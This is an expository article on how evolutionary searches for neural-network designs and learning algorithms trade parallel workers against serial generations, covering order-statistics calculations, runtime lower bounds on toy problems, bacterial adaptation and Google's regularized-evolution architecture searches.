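# Serial generations and parallel compute in evolutionary search for learning algorithms

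## How an evolutionary search spends workers and time

An evolutionary search starts from a few possible solutions to a problem, scores each, drops the poor ones, makes randomly altered copies of the good ones, and scores the copies in turn. Nobody running the search has to know why one solution beats another. *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms* (Arnold, 2007) describes a case from coffee blending, where M. Herdy replaced the experts' rules of thumb with random steps. Experts tasted five blends at a time and picked the best. After 11 rounds they could not tell the blend from the target taste, although its composition was very different from what they would have chosen.

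In this example, each blend is a candidate, and the five together form the population. A random change to a recipe is a mutation, the tasting is the fitness evaluation, and the picking is selection. A generation is one round of choosing parents, varying them and scoring their offspring. The offspring number, λ, is the number of variants tested side by side in one generation, which is five here.

In a search for learning algorithms, each candidate is a program, a neural-network design, or a setting of hyperparameters (numbers, such as the size of a learning step, that are fixed before training starts). Evaluating the fitness of a network design usually means training it. *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Liang, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2023) reports that a simple network may train in a few minutes and a larger one may take several days. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture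 Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) estimates that a typical search over 1,000 designs can take 700 GPU-days, or about 17 hours per design on one graphics processor.

### Two budgets

Let τ stand for the evaluation time, the wall-clock time that one test takes. Suppose a laboratory has W workers, each a processor or group of processors that tests one candidate at a time, and lets them run for a time T. Each worker finishes T/τ tests, so together they finish

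W · T/τ evaluations.

More machines raise this number in proportion. They do nothing for the other quantity that matters, the serial depth: the number of evaluations that had to happen one after another to reach a given candidate. A child cannot profit from its parent's score before the parent's test has ended, so

serial depth ≤ T/τ,

whatever W may be. Herdy's tasters judged about 55 blends, but the depth of the search was 11, and more tasters would not have deepened it.

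A search can complete far more evaluations in total than it can in sequence. *A Fitness Landscape View on the Tuning of an Asynchronous Master-Worker EA* (2021) describes a search for nuclear reactor designs in which one simulation took about 40 minutes. With all workers busy, a result came in every 0.78 seconds, which implies about 3,000 workers and 69,000 results in a 15-hour run. But each worker had time for only 23 evaluations on average, so the longest chain of improvements the run could build was roughly 23.

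By the same arithmetic, the search over 1,000 network designs would finish in 17 hours with 1,000 processors and a single generation, but it would amount to choosing once from random guesses. Run as 20 generations of 50, it would take 14 days and could use only 50 processors at a time. Both versions would use 700 GPU-days.

When candidates are quick to test, workers and time limit a search less. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments run on much older hardware, a Connection Machine with 16,384 simple processors. It scored a whole generation of tiny networks in parallel, one network to each processor. Two hundred generations took about 90 minutes, or 27 seconds each. In one series, four of the five runs found a network that learned perfectly under all conditions, the quickest in 35 generations.

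### Generational and steady-state evolution

The bound T/τ assumes that every test takes equally long, but training runs vary in length. A *generational* (or synchronous) search scores every offspring before choosing the next parents. If a typical test takes an hour and the slowest of a hundred takes five hours, each generation lasts five hours, and most workers are idle for most of that time.

A *steady-state* (or asynchronous) search starts a new variant whenever a worker is free, using the best parents found so far. Liang and colleagues built a compromise between this and synchronous search. Their method keeps a queue of candidates ready for testing and breeds a new batch once a fixed number of results has come back, about a quarter of the total in their tuning. It ran more than twice as fast as the synchronous version when designing sorting networks, where test times vary little, and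 14 times as fast on a circuit-design task, where they vary a great deal. It was again a little over twice as fast in a search for image-captioning networks, though that figure comes from single large runs.

These speed-ups recover wasted time but don't shorten the tests themselves, and they introduce staleness. With W workers busy, about W other results arrive while a test runs, so a new variant's parent is about W results out of date when the variant gets its score. *FlashEvolve* (2026), a system for the asynchronous evolution of AI agents, therefore attaches a version number to each queued item. The more workers it runs, the more often an item descends from an old state of the pool. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a blunter remedy. Each result carries the version of the model it started from, and the coordinator discards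 the result if that version lags too far behind the current one. In one variant, the permitted lag is a single update.

Test time can also affect which candidates are selected. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) notes that on a flat landscape, where no candidate is better than another, asynchronous searches have tended to select candidates with unusually short or unusually long tests. Liang and colleagues worry mostly about a bias towards quick tests, since the networks that take longest to train may be the best.

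### What extra workers buy when improvements are common

Suppose that a child's score equals its parent's score plus a random amount, and that this amount follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Half of all mutations then help. A generation of λ children replaces the parent with the best child, and the expected gain is the expected maximum of λ normal draws. The chance that all λ draws fall below x is Φ(x)^λ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and φ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and so its mean, in units of σ:

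λ ∫ x Φ(x)^(λ−1) φ(x) dx.

This is a special case of the formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*. The integral has no simple closed form for general λ, but computers evaluate it easily. The table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 for λ = 10 and 2.51 for λ = 100. For larger samples, the approximation in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24 for λ = 1,000 and 3.86 for λ = 10,000. The exact integral gives 3.85 for λ = 10,000.

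The growth is slow because the normal distribution has a thin tail. The best of λ draws lies near the point that only one draw in λ exceeds. The tail falls off roughly as e^(−x²/2), and setting that equal to 1/λ gives x ≈ √(2 ln λ). Arnold calls this setting the line model and also concludes from it that progress per generation rises very slowly with the number of offspring.

Over 100 evaluation times, 100 workers gain 251σ and 10,000 workers gain 385σ, so a hundredfold increase in workers yields 54 percent more progress. The smaller group would match that gain if it ran for another 54 evaluation times.

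Suppose the search is limited to 10,000 evaluations in total. In this model, 10,000 workers use them all in one generation and gain 3.85σ, 100 workers gain 251σ over 100 generations, and ten workers gain about 1,540σ over 1,000 generations. A single worker that tests one child at a time, and keeps the parent whenever the child is worse, gains σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per test. It gains the most in total, nearly 4,000σ, but takes the longest, 10,000 evaluation times.

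### What they buy when improvements are rare

Now suppose that only one mutation in many helps at all. Let p be the chance that a trial improves on its parent, and let all improvements be equally large. One trial fails with probability 1 − p and all λ trials fail with probability (1 − p)^λ, so the chance that a generation contains at least one improvement is

1 − (1 − p)^λ.

While λ is much smaller than 1/p, this chance is very nearly λp, so doubling the workers finds improvements about twice as fast. At λ = 1/p the chance is about 0.63, and adding more workers beyond that helps little. The table below compares this case, with p = 1/1,000, to the previous one.

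| Workers (λ) | Common improvements: gain per generation | Gain in 100 generations | Rare improvements: chance of at least one per generation | Generations out of 100 that improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 154σ | 0.010 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 251σ | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 324σ | 0.63 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 385σ | nearly 1 | nearly 100 |

Here, going from 100 workers to 1,000 multiplies progress by 6.6, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by less than 1.6. With 10,000 workers, a generation contains ten improvements on average. A search that keeps only one of them wastes the rest, unless it can combine them in a single child.

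A sensible number of offspring, λ, is therefore near 1/p, where p is the chance that a single offspring is an improvement. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes an adaptive method based on this idea. In practice nobody knows p in advance, and it tends to shrink as improvements become harder to find. Lässig and Sudholt (2011), in *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, handle this by doubling λ after every generation that fails to find an improvement, and halving it or resetting it to one after a success. The theorems on parallel speed-up quantify how much such schemes can save.

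The two regimes are ends of one scale. *Runtime Analysis of the $(\mu + 1)$-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies a model suggested by Esteban Real, who has led several evolutionary searches for neural networks. In the model, a child's gain over its parent is normally distributed with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, so a typical mutation does harm when δ is positive. Half of all mutations help at δ = 0, but only one in 1,000 helps at δ = 3.09. At δ = 3.09, if the parent survives whenever all its children are worse, 100 workers gain 0.027 per generation on average and 10,000 workers gain 0.76, about 28 times as much. Going from 10,000 to a million workers multiplies the gain by only 2.3. Adding workers therefore helps most when a single trial almost always fails, and helps less once nearly every generation includes a success.

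### Where the model is too simple

Both calculations assume that trials are independent, which is false when the source of variants repeats ideas. If 10,000 variants contain only 1,000 distinct ones, the generation gains 3.24σ and the other 9,000 tests add nothing to the gain.

The mutation size is fixed too, which somewhat understates the benefit of extra workers. A large generation can use larger mutations, because one of its many children is still likely to turn out well. Arnold's sphere model, in which the search closes in on an optimum in a space of many dimensions, shows this effect. With the best mutation size for each λ, progress grows as the square of the best-of-λ figure, so 10,000 workers make 2.4 times the progress of 100 instead of 1.5 times, which is still a small gain for 100 times as many workers.

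Scores are also noisy, because two training runs of the same design seldom end at the same result. In Arnold's line model, noise divides the gain per generation by √(1 + ϑ²), where ϑ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by σ. If the noise is twice as large as the true variation, 10,000 workers gain 1.72σ instead of 3.85σ. Extra workers can recover some of this loss by repeating tests, a use for parallel machines that the noise-free model leaves out. If the same 10,000 workers test 625 candidates sixteen times each and average the scores, the noise falls to a quarter and the gain rises to about 2.78σ in the same wall-clock time.

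Noise also changes the best population size. Lengler and Ravi analyse a search that makes one child at a time and keeps the best μ candidates as possible parents. Without noise, progress per evaluation falls roughly as (log μ)/μ, and their analysis and simulations suggest that a single parent is best. When they added noise to the simulations, small populations slowed down by several orders of magnitude in the worst case, and the best μ rose above one. This is probably because a mediocre candidate with a lucky score can block better ones for a long time if it is the only parent. They leave open whether the best μ stays above one in the long run.

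The boldest assumption is that improvements never run out, because further generations can stop helping long before the time runs out. In *EVIL* (2026), a search in which language models write algorithms for time series and event data, one run lasted 800 iterations instead of the usual 100. It found 21 successive new best programs on the validation data, the last of them roughly 400 lines long. The validation gains were tiny, and there was no noticeable gain on the test data. *EVIL* lists noisy scores, a small validation set and overly easy benchmarks among the possible explanations, so better algorithms may still exist. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) reports a similar stall in numerical optimization on a graphics processor, where an algorithm stagnated although evaluations were plentiful and took little compute.

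### Ways around the limit T/τ

When a search is limited by too few serial generations, it can be improved by shortening the test, reusing work between tests, or making each variant better.

A shorter test lets a search run more generations and test more candidates in the same time. Suppose a proxy task, a smaller test that stands in for the full one, takes a tenth of the time. A hundred workers then complete 1,000 generations instead of 100, and in the model of common improvements they gain 2,508σ. Ten times the workers with the old test would have gained 324σ. The proxy would still come out ahead with random errors more than seven times as large as σ, but a proxy that systematically favours the wrong candidates leads the search astray faster. One safeguard is a longer test at the end. In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), each candidate program improves a mathematical construction over several rounds,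 and the search uses few rounds to score programs during evolution and more for the final validation.

With reuse, a child can start training from its parent's partly trained weights instead of from scratch. Many rounds of selection then fit inside one training run, which is the idea behind population-based training.

Better variants raise σ or p, and so the gain from every generation. With 100 workers, doubling σ doubles the gain per generation. Getting the same gain with σ unchanged would take more than two million workers. *Evolutionary Generative Optimization* (2025) offers some evidence that better variants can speed up a search. It uses a learned generator to propose candidates, and on large numerical benchmarks it converged within 10 generations, while rival methods often needed tens to thousands to reach comparable results. But those tests take far less time than training a network,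 and a generator that learns from past results has the fewest to learn from in searches where each result takes a day of training.

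## Proved limits on replacing generations with parallel trials

The calculations above measure progress per generation in a search that never runs out of improvements. Theorists have also studied how many generations a search needs to reach a fixed goal and how far parallel trials can reduce that number, mostly using toy problems in which each candidate is a string of n bits.

One of these, OneMax, scores a string by counting its ones. Another, LeadingOnes, counts only the ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores three on OneMax and two on LeadingOnes. The string of all ones scores highest on both. The search receives only scores, so it has to find the right value for each bit. The simplest parallel search is the (1+λ) algorithm, which keeps one parent. In each generation it makes λ copies of the parent and flips each bit of each copy with probability 1/n. The best copy then replaces the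 parent, unless it scores worse.

### OneMax, where improvements can come in any order

With one offspring per generation, the algorithm needs on the order of n ln n tests to solve OneMax, and it spends much of that effort fixing the last few wrong bits. When only one bit is wrong, a child must flip that bit and no others to solve the problem. For n = 1,000, this happens about once in 2,700 tries.

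More offspring shorten these waits. Lässig and Sudholt call a speed-up linear if λ workers divide the number of generations by something proportional to λ, so that the total number of tests stays about the same. De Jong, Jansen and Wegener (2004), in *On the Choice of Offspring Population Size in Evolutionary Algorithms*, studied where this ends for the (1+λ) algorithm. On OneMax it ends at a λ of order

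(ln n)(ln ln n)/(ln ln ln n).

Leaving out constants, that is about 20 workers for n = 1,000 and about 38 for n = 1,000,000.

Beyond that point, extra offspring help mainly by making larger steps possible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bits are wrong. A child that flips three random bits corrects all three about once in a thousand tries, and a child that flips six corrects all six about once in a million. A thousand offspring therefore allow a step of about three bits, and a million allow about six.

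A counting argument explains why the gain is only logarithmic. The (1+λ) algorithm passes one fact from each generation to the next: which of the λ + 1 strings survived. Suppose we fix all its random draws in advance. Its parent after t generations then depends only on t such outcomes, so there are at most (λ+1)^t strings that it could be. But the algorithm treats zeros and ones alike, so it has to work just as well if the best string is any other of the 2ⁿ possible strings. To be able to reach most of them, it needs

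t ≥ n / log₂(λ+1), approximately.

For n = 1,000, this gives 100 generations with a thousand offspring and 50 with a million. Identifying the best of a thousand offspring takes ten yes-or-no answers, and identifying the best of a million takes only twenty.

### A floor for every mutation-only search

A more elaborate search could store every string it has tested, with its score, and choose parents from the whole collection. Badkobeh, Lehre and Sudholt (2014), in *Unbiased Black-Box Complexity of Parallel Search*, proved a lower bound that also covers such searches, and Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, extended it. The bound has two main conditions. The search must make each new string from a single earlier string, which rules out crossover (combining parts of several parents), and its mutations must be unbiased, meaning that they treat all positions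 and both bit values alike. The search can otherwise use any strategy, including changing its mutation rate at any time.

Suppose that such a search tests λ strings per generation, with λ no larger than e^√n, on any function with a single best string. On average it then needs at least on the order of

n/ln λ + (n ln n)/λ

generations. For n = 1,000 the condition on λ allows more than ten trillion workers, so it hardly matters. The second term is the work of a single-worker search divided among the workers, and it dominates only when λ is small. The first term is about 145 for a thousand workers and about 72 for a million.

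Lehre and Sudholt prove this by following the best string found so far. They give the search a head start, with at most a sixteenth of the bits wrong. However many bits a mutation flips, the chance that it then improves on the best string by z bits is at most about 2^(−z/2). Testing λ offspring multiplies this chance by at most λ, so a generation seldom gains much more than 2 log₂ λ bits, which is about 20 for a thousand offspring and 40 for a million. Dividing the remaining distance by this gain gives the n/ln λ term.

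The bound is tight for OneMax, because a (1+λ) algorithm matches it up to a constant factor if it flips several bits per child while many are wrong and fewer as it nears the optimum. At the usual average of one flip per child, the algorithm is slower by a factor of order ln ln λ when λ is large. Even the best mutation-only search stops speeding up linearly once λ reaches the order of ln n · ln ln n, or about 13 workers for n = 1,000.

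The constants left out of these figures are large. In the version of the theorem with an explicit constant, the floor is n/(60 ln λ) generations, which is between two and three for n = 1,000 and a thousand workers. For the same case, Lehre and Sudholt prove an upper bound of about 850 generations for the best algorithm. The figure of 145 is therefore a guide to scale. The theorem firmly establishes the shape of the curve, in which squaring the number of workers halves the floor.

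The explicit version is also stronger because it holds with a probability that approaches one very quickly as n grows, even when the function has a very large number of optima. Lehre and Sudholt use this to show that, on many problems, the same lower bound applies to finding any local optimum or even coming close to one, so a search cannot avoid the limit just by settling for a solution near the best.

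### LeadingOnes, where improvements must come in order

On LeadingOnes, a mutation raises the score only if it flips the first zero and leaves all the ones before it unchanged. The chance of this is about 1/n at the start of the search and never much higher, so a single worker needs on the order of n² tests, or a million for n = 1,000.

The speed-up here is linear up to λ = n. Lässig and Sudholt had shown that it stays linear at least that far, and Lehre and Sudholt confirmed that it stops being linear beyond that point. This agrees with the earlier rule that a sensible λ is near 1/p, since p is of order 1/n here. The table gives the lower bounds for n = 1,000, omitting constants.

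| Workers (λ) | OneMax: generations | LeadingOnes: generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,900 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 690 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 217 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 72 | 145 |

A thousand workers speed up LeadingOnes efficiently because improvements are so rare, but beyond that the need to fix the bits in order limits the speedup. With a million workers, each generation contains hundreds of children that have fixed the first zero, and nearly all of them have made the same improvement. Selection has not yet improved the later bits because they do not affect the score, so a child gains more than one point only if the bits after the first zero happen to be ones already. The figure of 145 in the last row may be too low, since the known upper bound for the (1+λ) algorithm stays at order n, or 1,000 generations, however many workers it has.

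*Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (Kou and Wang, 2026) extends this kind of obstacle beyond mutation to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a learned function. The result covers any algorithm that queries the function at polynomially many points in each round. For certain mixtures of bell curves in d dimensions, the number of rounds must grow at least roughly as d^(1/3), and for certain boxes it must grow in proportion to d. The proof for the mixtures divides the hidden information into blocks and shows that, with high probability, each round reveals at most one more block. The theorem concerns sampling rather than optimization, but it shows that when information must be discovered in a strict order, parallel queries can fail to replace sequential rounds, even if the algorithm can choose any queries.

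### Large populations of bacteria

Bacteria that reproduce without exchanging genes are a natural counterpart to mutation-only search, and their populations can be far larger than any computer cluster. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher (2007) calculate how fast such a population adapts. Their simplest model has N individuals, each with probability U of acquiring a beneficial mutation per generation, and every such mutation raises the growth rate by the same amount s.

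In a small population, one mutation spreads to everyone before the next one appears. Beneficial mutations arise at rate NU, a fraction s of them survive the early period when chance can wipe them out, and each survivor adds s to the growth rate. Adaptation therefore proceeds at speed

v = N·U·s²,

and doubling the population doubles the speed. In a large population, many improved lineages grow at once and compete. The speed is then approximately

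v ≈ 2s² ln(Ns) / ln²(s/U).

If s is 0.01, increasing the population from a hundred million bacteria to ten billion raises the speed by only a third. Most beneficial mutations occur in individuals that already lag behind the fittest few and whose descendants will die out. The extra bacteria help only because the fittest lineage takes longer to overrun a larger population, which gives it time to build up a bigger lead.

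Part of this slowdown has no equivalent in a computer search. With s = 0.01 and a hundred million bacteria, a better lineage needs about 1,400 generations to take over, whereas a program can copy the best candidate to every worker at once. The model also assumes a steady supply of equal improvements that do not interact. The logarithm in Desai and Fisher's formula thus comes from a different mechanism than the logarithm in the OneMax bound, and neither result is evidence for the other.

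In *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations*, de Visser and colleagues (1999) tested how mutation supply affects adaptation in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Strains without the DNA repair gene *mutS* produced new mutations about 30 times as fast as normal. In some conditions the extra mutations sped up adaptation, but not in proportion to the supply.

On a landscape with many local peaks, large populations can even do worse in the long run. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacteria on such landscapes and found that large populations adapted faster but often became trapped on a local peak. Smaller populations took more random paths and sometimes found higher peaks. De Jong and colleagues constructed artificial problems on which a larger λ drastically increases the number of generations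 needed.

### Which assumptions fail for program search

Programs differ from bit strings in ways that can raise or lower the minimum number of generations. The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows what n, the number of separate decisions a search has to get right, is for a learning algorithm. There is also little theory outside toy problems. *Running-time Analysis of (μ+λ) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation* (2025) describes the analysis of population-based algorithms as still at an early stage for combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Most theorems also measure the time to reach the optimum, while a laboratory would be happy with a program that is better than the last. *When Switching Algorithms Helps* (2026) gives upper bounds on the time the (1+λ) algorithm takes to reach a given quality on OneMax, and its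 authors knew of no earlier results of that kind.

Crossover can lower the minimum number of generations, sometimes dramatically. For example, a search can test a string of 1,000 bits alongside 1,000 copies, each with a different bit flipped. A child that combines all the flips that raised the score solves OneMax in the second generation. Without crossover, the counting argument gave a minimum of about 100 generations for the (1+λ) algorithm with the same number of workers. Combining flips works because each bit adds to the score independently. It fails on LeadingOnes, where flipping a bit beyond the first zero leaves the score unchanged. How much crossover would help a search for programs therefore depends on whether improvements found separately still work together. Biologists have long given a similar explanation for the advantage of sex. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in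 Sexual Populations* describes how recombination can speed up adaptation by bringing together beneficial mutations that would otherwise compete.

Informed mutation also breaks the theorem's conditions, because a source of variants that favours promising changes is biased. Lifting restrictions on a search can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs, even without parallel workers. *Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (2010) reports that standard searches need on the order of n ln n tests on OneMax, while an algorithm that can propose any string needs on the order of n/ln n. For n = 1,000, that is about 6,900 tests against 145, ignoring constant factors. Doerr and Lengler's *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016) covers a version of LeadingOnes in which the order of the bits is unknown. There, a search that keeps only its best string needs on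 the order of n² tests, and an unrestricted one needs on the order of n ln ln n.

Using language models to propose informed variants may make serial depth more valuable. *The Little Scientist* (2026) notes that evolutionary search is trivial to run in parallel, while a search that forms hypotheses is inherently sequential because each step builds on the diagnosis of the last. Experiments have not established the best way to divide compute between parallel trials and serial generations. According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), Oved and colleagues tried various splits of a fixed budget between initial seeds and evolutionary generations, and found that the ranking of strategies can reverse as the budget changes.

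Noisy scores cannot lower the minimum number of generations. A search with exact scores could add random errors to them itself, so any search that succeeds with noise would also succeed without it. Noise does require more tests, but parallel workers can do much of this extra work. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) examines how many rounds of testing it takes to answer a question, such as which of several options is best, from noisy results. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (2026) proves a faster saving for a more specialized problem. In that problem, planning every test in advance multiplies the number of tests by some factor, compared with a search that has unlimited rounds, and each additional round of feedback reduces that factor to about its logarithm until it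 reaches one. A factor of a million would fall to 14 with one extra round, to less than 3 with two, and to one with three.

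## Regularized evolution: image-network designs that take hours to test

In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Google ran evolutionary searches for neural networks that classify images. Training one candidate took anywhere from seconds to many hours. Most of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for the final test.

### Starting from a single layer

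*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) tested how far evolution could get with very little human guidance. It began with 1,000 single-layer networks, all of which classified images very badly. They had no convolutions, the pattern-detecting filters that image networks usually rely on.

The search used 250 workers. Each drew two networks from the population at random, deleted the less accurate one, copied the other and made one random change to the copy. It then trained the copy and returned it to the population with its score. Choosing which network to copy in this way is called tournament selection. A change could insert a convolution, resize a filter or alter the learning rate, and one option changed nothing and just gave the network more training. The workers communicated only through files on a shared disk, so none had to wait for another.

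Each training run made about 28 passes over the training images, too few to fully train a large network. A child therefore kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape the mutation did not change, so training accumulated from one generation to the next.

Five runs averaged 94.1 percent test accuracy, and the best network reached 94.6 percent. Strong hand-designed networks of the time scored 93.4 to 96.7 percent. A single run without inherited weights reached 92.2 percent in the same time on the same hardware, so inheriting weights removed about a quarter of the errors.

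When workers copied and deleted networks at random, without selection, the result was only 87.3 percent. This control exaggerates the value of selection because the workers did about 1/450 as much arithmetic as in an evolutionary run. They produced mostly small networks that trained quickly, so they spent much of their time on setup.

Real and colleagues also varied the population size while holding the wall-clock time fixed. Larger populations found more accurate networks, but the number of workers was always a quarter of the population, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a larger population from that of more workers. They suggest that small populations get stuck. In a population of two, a network that any single mutation would make worse will always beat its children, even if two mutations together would improve it.

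Longer tests also helped, although they left time for fewer rounds of selection. With more training per test, a lineage needed fewer of the "mutations" that only continue training.

Because networks inherited weights, a poor design that happened to receive extra training could outscore a better one. In ten experiments on stalled populations, erasing all the weights three times in succession lowered accuracy at first but tended to raise it in the end. The researchers also tried three forms of crossover, which combined two parents' structures, their weights, or one parent's structure with the other's mutation probabilities. None improved the results, which is weak evidence that improvements found separately did not combine as easily as they do on OneMax.

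### Removing the oldest member

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018, final version 2019), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues searched a much narrower space, taken from an earlier Google project called NASNet. Human designers had fixed the overall network as a stack of two kinds of building block, called cells, and the search only had to fill in the cells. Each cell contains five combinations, and each combination takes two earlier outputs, applies an operation such as a convolution to each, and adds the results. A design therefore consists of about 40 choices.

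The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train 100 random designs. These form the population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and select the most accurate.
3. Copy it with one random change, either a different operation or a different input.
4. Train the copy from scratch and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, however accurate it is, and return to step 2.

Many workers carry out steps 2 to 5 at the same time. The last step is new, since standard tournament selection removes the worst member of the sample instead. That lets a mediocre design that scored well by luck stay for the whole run and produce many children. Under the age rule, a design survives only through descendants that score well when they are trained from scratch.

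Real and colleagues tested this explanation on a noisy version of OneMax, with random errors as large as those they had seen in neural networks. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, but the age rule did much better on long ones. In small experiments with real networks, the age rule gave higher accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and design space.

They then compared evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a controller proposes designs and learns from their scores. All three methods used the same design space, training code and hardware, and each had five runs of about seven days on 450 graphics processors. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy, and both clearly beat random search. Evolution took roughly half as long as reinforcement learning to reach half of the final accuracy, but the researchers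 caution that the size of the advantage depends heavily on how one measures speed.

The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, misclassified 3.34 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images. NASNet-A, the best design from the earlier project, misclassified 3.41 percent at nearly the same size. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9 percent accuracy, but only after the researchers enlarged it to 469 million parameters. At about 87 million parameters it scored 82.8 percent, against 82.7 percent for a slightly larger NASNet-A. The search method therefore made little difference to the final score.

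### Forty-four tests in a row

Each large run trained about 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over seven days. That is 75,600 GPU-hours, or about 3.8 hours per network. At that rate, one GPU could train about 44 networks in the week. If every test had taken equally long, no line of descent could have been more than about 44 networks long.

The age rule keeps the search close to this limit. About 450 other networks finish training while one network trains, enough to replace the population of 100 more than four times, so a parent must have finished training within about the last 50 minutes. A network waits an average of 25 minutes after its 3.8 hours of training before producing a child, which gives about 40 generations in a week. Without the age rule, a lucky network from the second day could still be producing children on the sixth, and those lineages would have far fewer generations.

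Forty single changes are just about enough to revise each of the 40 choices once. A second week would probably have gained little, since evolution and reinforcement learning both appeared to be levelling off towards the same accuracy. When the researchers later had 900 of Google's own AI chips for five days, they used much of the extra computation to train larger networks for longer. The resulting design set a CIFAR-10 record of 2.13 percent error.

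### Fast networks reproduce more often

The 44 is an average. In the same week, a line of networks that each train in two hours could go through 84 rounds, but a line that needs six hours per network only 28. A fast network also becomes available as a parent sooner, and its children may enter the population while slower networks are still training. *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction* (2026) describes the resulting evaluation-time bias, in which a steady-state search selects quickly tested candidates as parents more often, regardless of their quality. *Evaluation-Time Bias in Quasi-Generational and Steady-State Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms* (Scott and De Jong, 2016) is one formal study of this bias.

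The bias towards fast networks may have influenced the Google searches. The evolved networks needed much less computation than those found by reinforcement learning, and Real and colleagues speculate that fast networks did well because they reproduced quickly. They did not run a generational search to test this. The bias can be useful. Karns and Desell (2025) describe earlier work that treats it as a form of parsimony pressure, a push towards small solutions that researchers often add to a search on purpose.

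Liang and colleagues noted that the best candidates may be slow to test. If a promising kind of network takes three times as long to train, it gets a third as many rounds of refinement and may lose for that reason alone. *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias* (2021) shows this bias on artificial problems with separate regions of good solutions, where asynchronous search converged on the region that was quicker to test. When test times did not differ in this way, asynchronous search did no worse than the alternatives.

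A search can reduce the bias by changing how candidates compete. In *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs*, differences in test time did not affect the algorithm GOMEA in most cases. GOMEA compares each new solution only with the one it came from, so quick candidates cannot take over the whole population.

### The challenge from random search

In the Google comparison, random search wasted compute by training every design in full. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two more efficient versions. The first stopped poor designs early. Each random design started with one pass through the training data, and only the best quarter went on to four times as much training, up to a maximum of 300 passes. This version examined more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days, and the best had an average error of 3.03 percent on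 CIFAR-10. The second version, which shared weights between designs, reached 2.85 percent in 9.7 GPU-days.

For comparison, Li and Talwalkar list an evolved network, AmoebaNet-B, at 2.55 percent error and 3,150 GPU-days, or about 325 times as much compute. This is not a controlled comparison, because they did not run evolution and AmoebaNet-B came from a different design space. In their own runs, DARTS, which adjusts a design by following gradients, reached 2.78 percent, and six runs of random search with shared weights ranged from 2.85 to 3.00 percent. These results suggest that evolution's advantage was small relative to the compute it used, but they do not contradict the Google finding that evolution beats random search with equal compute.

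Random search does well when good candidates are common. If one design in 100 is good, a single parallel round of 300 random designs finds at least one 95 percent of the time, and a round of 700 almost always does. Further generations help only by finding rarer designs, which may be barely better. The NASNet cell space is probably close to this case, because its designers built much of what they knew into it. In AutoML-Zero's space of programs, by contrast, almost every candidate fails.

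In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) replied that most of the negative results came from small datasets or heavily restricted design spaces. They searched three progressively larger spaces for ImageNet networks that had to run within a fixed time. The table shows validation accuracy in percent. A guided search took about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs.

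| Possible designs | Average random design | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.6 |

The guided search's advantage over the best of 250 random designs grew from 0.7 points in the smallest space to 1.7 in the largest. The best random design was only about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. If the accuracies had followed a normal distribution, it would have been about 2.8 above, roughly level with the guided search. Near the top of these spaces, extra random trials therefore improve the best result even less than the formula for the best of λ normal draws predicts.

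The guided search used reinforcement learning, so its results support evolution only by analogy. It also did little more than match the best known networks in each space. Training methods mattered about as much as design. When Bender and colleagues retrained an older network, MobileNetV2, with their own settings, its test accuracy rose by 1.3 points. In the smallest space, guided search beat random search by only about one point on the same test.

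### One set of weights for every candidate

Weight sharing reduces the compute needed to test each design by training all the candidates together, as parts of one large network that contains every option in the design space. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) used this method to search with one-thousandth of the compute of standard architecture search. The design it found had an error of 2.89 percent on CIFAR-10, against 2.65 percent for NASNet.

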